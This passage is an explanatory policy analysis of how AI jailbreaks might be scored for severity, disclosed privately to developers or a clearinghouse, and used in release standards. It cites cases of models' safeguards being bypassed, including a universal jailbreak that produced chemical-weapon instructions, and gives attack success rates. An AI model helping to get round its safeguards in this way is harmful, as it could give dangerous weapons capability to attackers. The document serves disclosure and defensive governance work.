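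Scoring a technique zero for discoverability because a trusted researcher keeps it confidential seems more doubtful. Criminals may find it independently, and the score can rise overnight if someone talks to a reporter. An operator would do better to estimate how long a capable stranger would need to find the technique.

CNAS proposes four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth roughly match Anthropic's. Depth distinguishes a bypass that works for one question from one that survives a long conversation or an extended task in which the model acts by itself. The distinction is useful because the second kind can take longer to develop. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards for single-turn conversations within hours, but took days to extend the jailbreak to longer autonomous tasks. Anthropic's draft covers some of this under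 breadth, since a broad technique is more likely to work at every step, but a separate criterion would be clearer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the draft and want other developers to join it, but object that companies score reports about their own products and have reason to play them down. The CJS rule that assessors can only raise the total helps a little, but not if the company has set the capability gain to zero at the start. They suggest allowing appeals to an independent expert and publishing how often a company overrules the expert.

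Software security has used such scores for decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws, and with two later systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC guides the user to a decision through a series of questions. These later systems suggest that people choosing which flaws to fix first needed more than a severity score.

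Since July, uptake has mostly taken the form of further proposals. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the idea has moved from one company's draft to an industry group's. The harder test will be whether two companies assign the same level to the same bypass.

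### Reporting it privately

A useful report contains the input, the saved replies, the model version, the number of successes and attempts, and the comparison with other tools. It should go privately to the developer first, because anyone can copy a technique posted on social media before the developer has a fix. If the same technique works on several companies' models, the report should go to all of them.

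Reporting a jailbreak to the model's developer can be difficult in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a definite route for doing so. Both run bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join. Participants sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

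The channel Anthropic opened after the June dispute for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better. Anybody can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing and covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to start work on the most severe ones as soon as it has confirmed them.

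Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, warn every affected company and set a deadline after which the researcher may publish. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper hunts for jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. However, the restrictions they quote come from the companies' own rules.

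A clearinghouse would have been useful in June. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to infer which report had prompted the order. With a shared document and an independent attempt to reproduce the result, the two sides could at least have argued about the same evidence.

### Can "no jailbreak at all" be a release standard?

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The evidence supports this prediction. In December 2025, Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every leading system the institute had tested could be jailbroken. Newer models are still vulnerable. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 5.7 percent for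 Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

But the objection that such a standard would stop every release is about cost, and Anthropic bears much of that cost. If a model could help an amateur cause mass deaths, stopping its release might be right. A better objection is that nobody can verify that a model meets the standard. Testers can show that a jailbreak exists, but failing to find one may only mean they didn't look hard enough. The rule would therefore favour companies that test little and keep outsiders away. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned of a similar danger in the government's order. In posts on X that Ma reports, he said labs might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with officials.

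A regulator could set a workable standard by requiring that no open bypass exceed a stated severity, and that independent experts with full knowledge of the defences fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. The number of hours would rise with the harm the model could do. Somebody would have to keep testing after release, because attackers will keep looking for bypasses.

FAR.AI's leaderboard came with another option, a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" that lists only defences some developers already use. An auditor can check such a list quickly, and no company can claim it is impossible to meet. But a developer could implement every defence badly, and a list limited to the industry's best current practice may be too weak for a more capable model.

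No one has decided who would set the limit. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the US organisation through which brokers regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies plan to run it without government oversight and hope to start by early 2027. Self-regulation would produce a common scale quickly, but it would also let the companies decide when their own products are too dangerous to sell. Anthropic itself has argued that government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

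CNAS also lists milder options between release and recall, such as patching the bypass or limiting access to users who have proved their identity. Anthropic had already similarly limited Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners.
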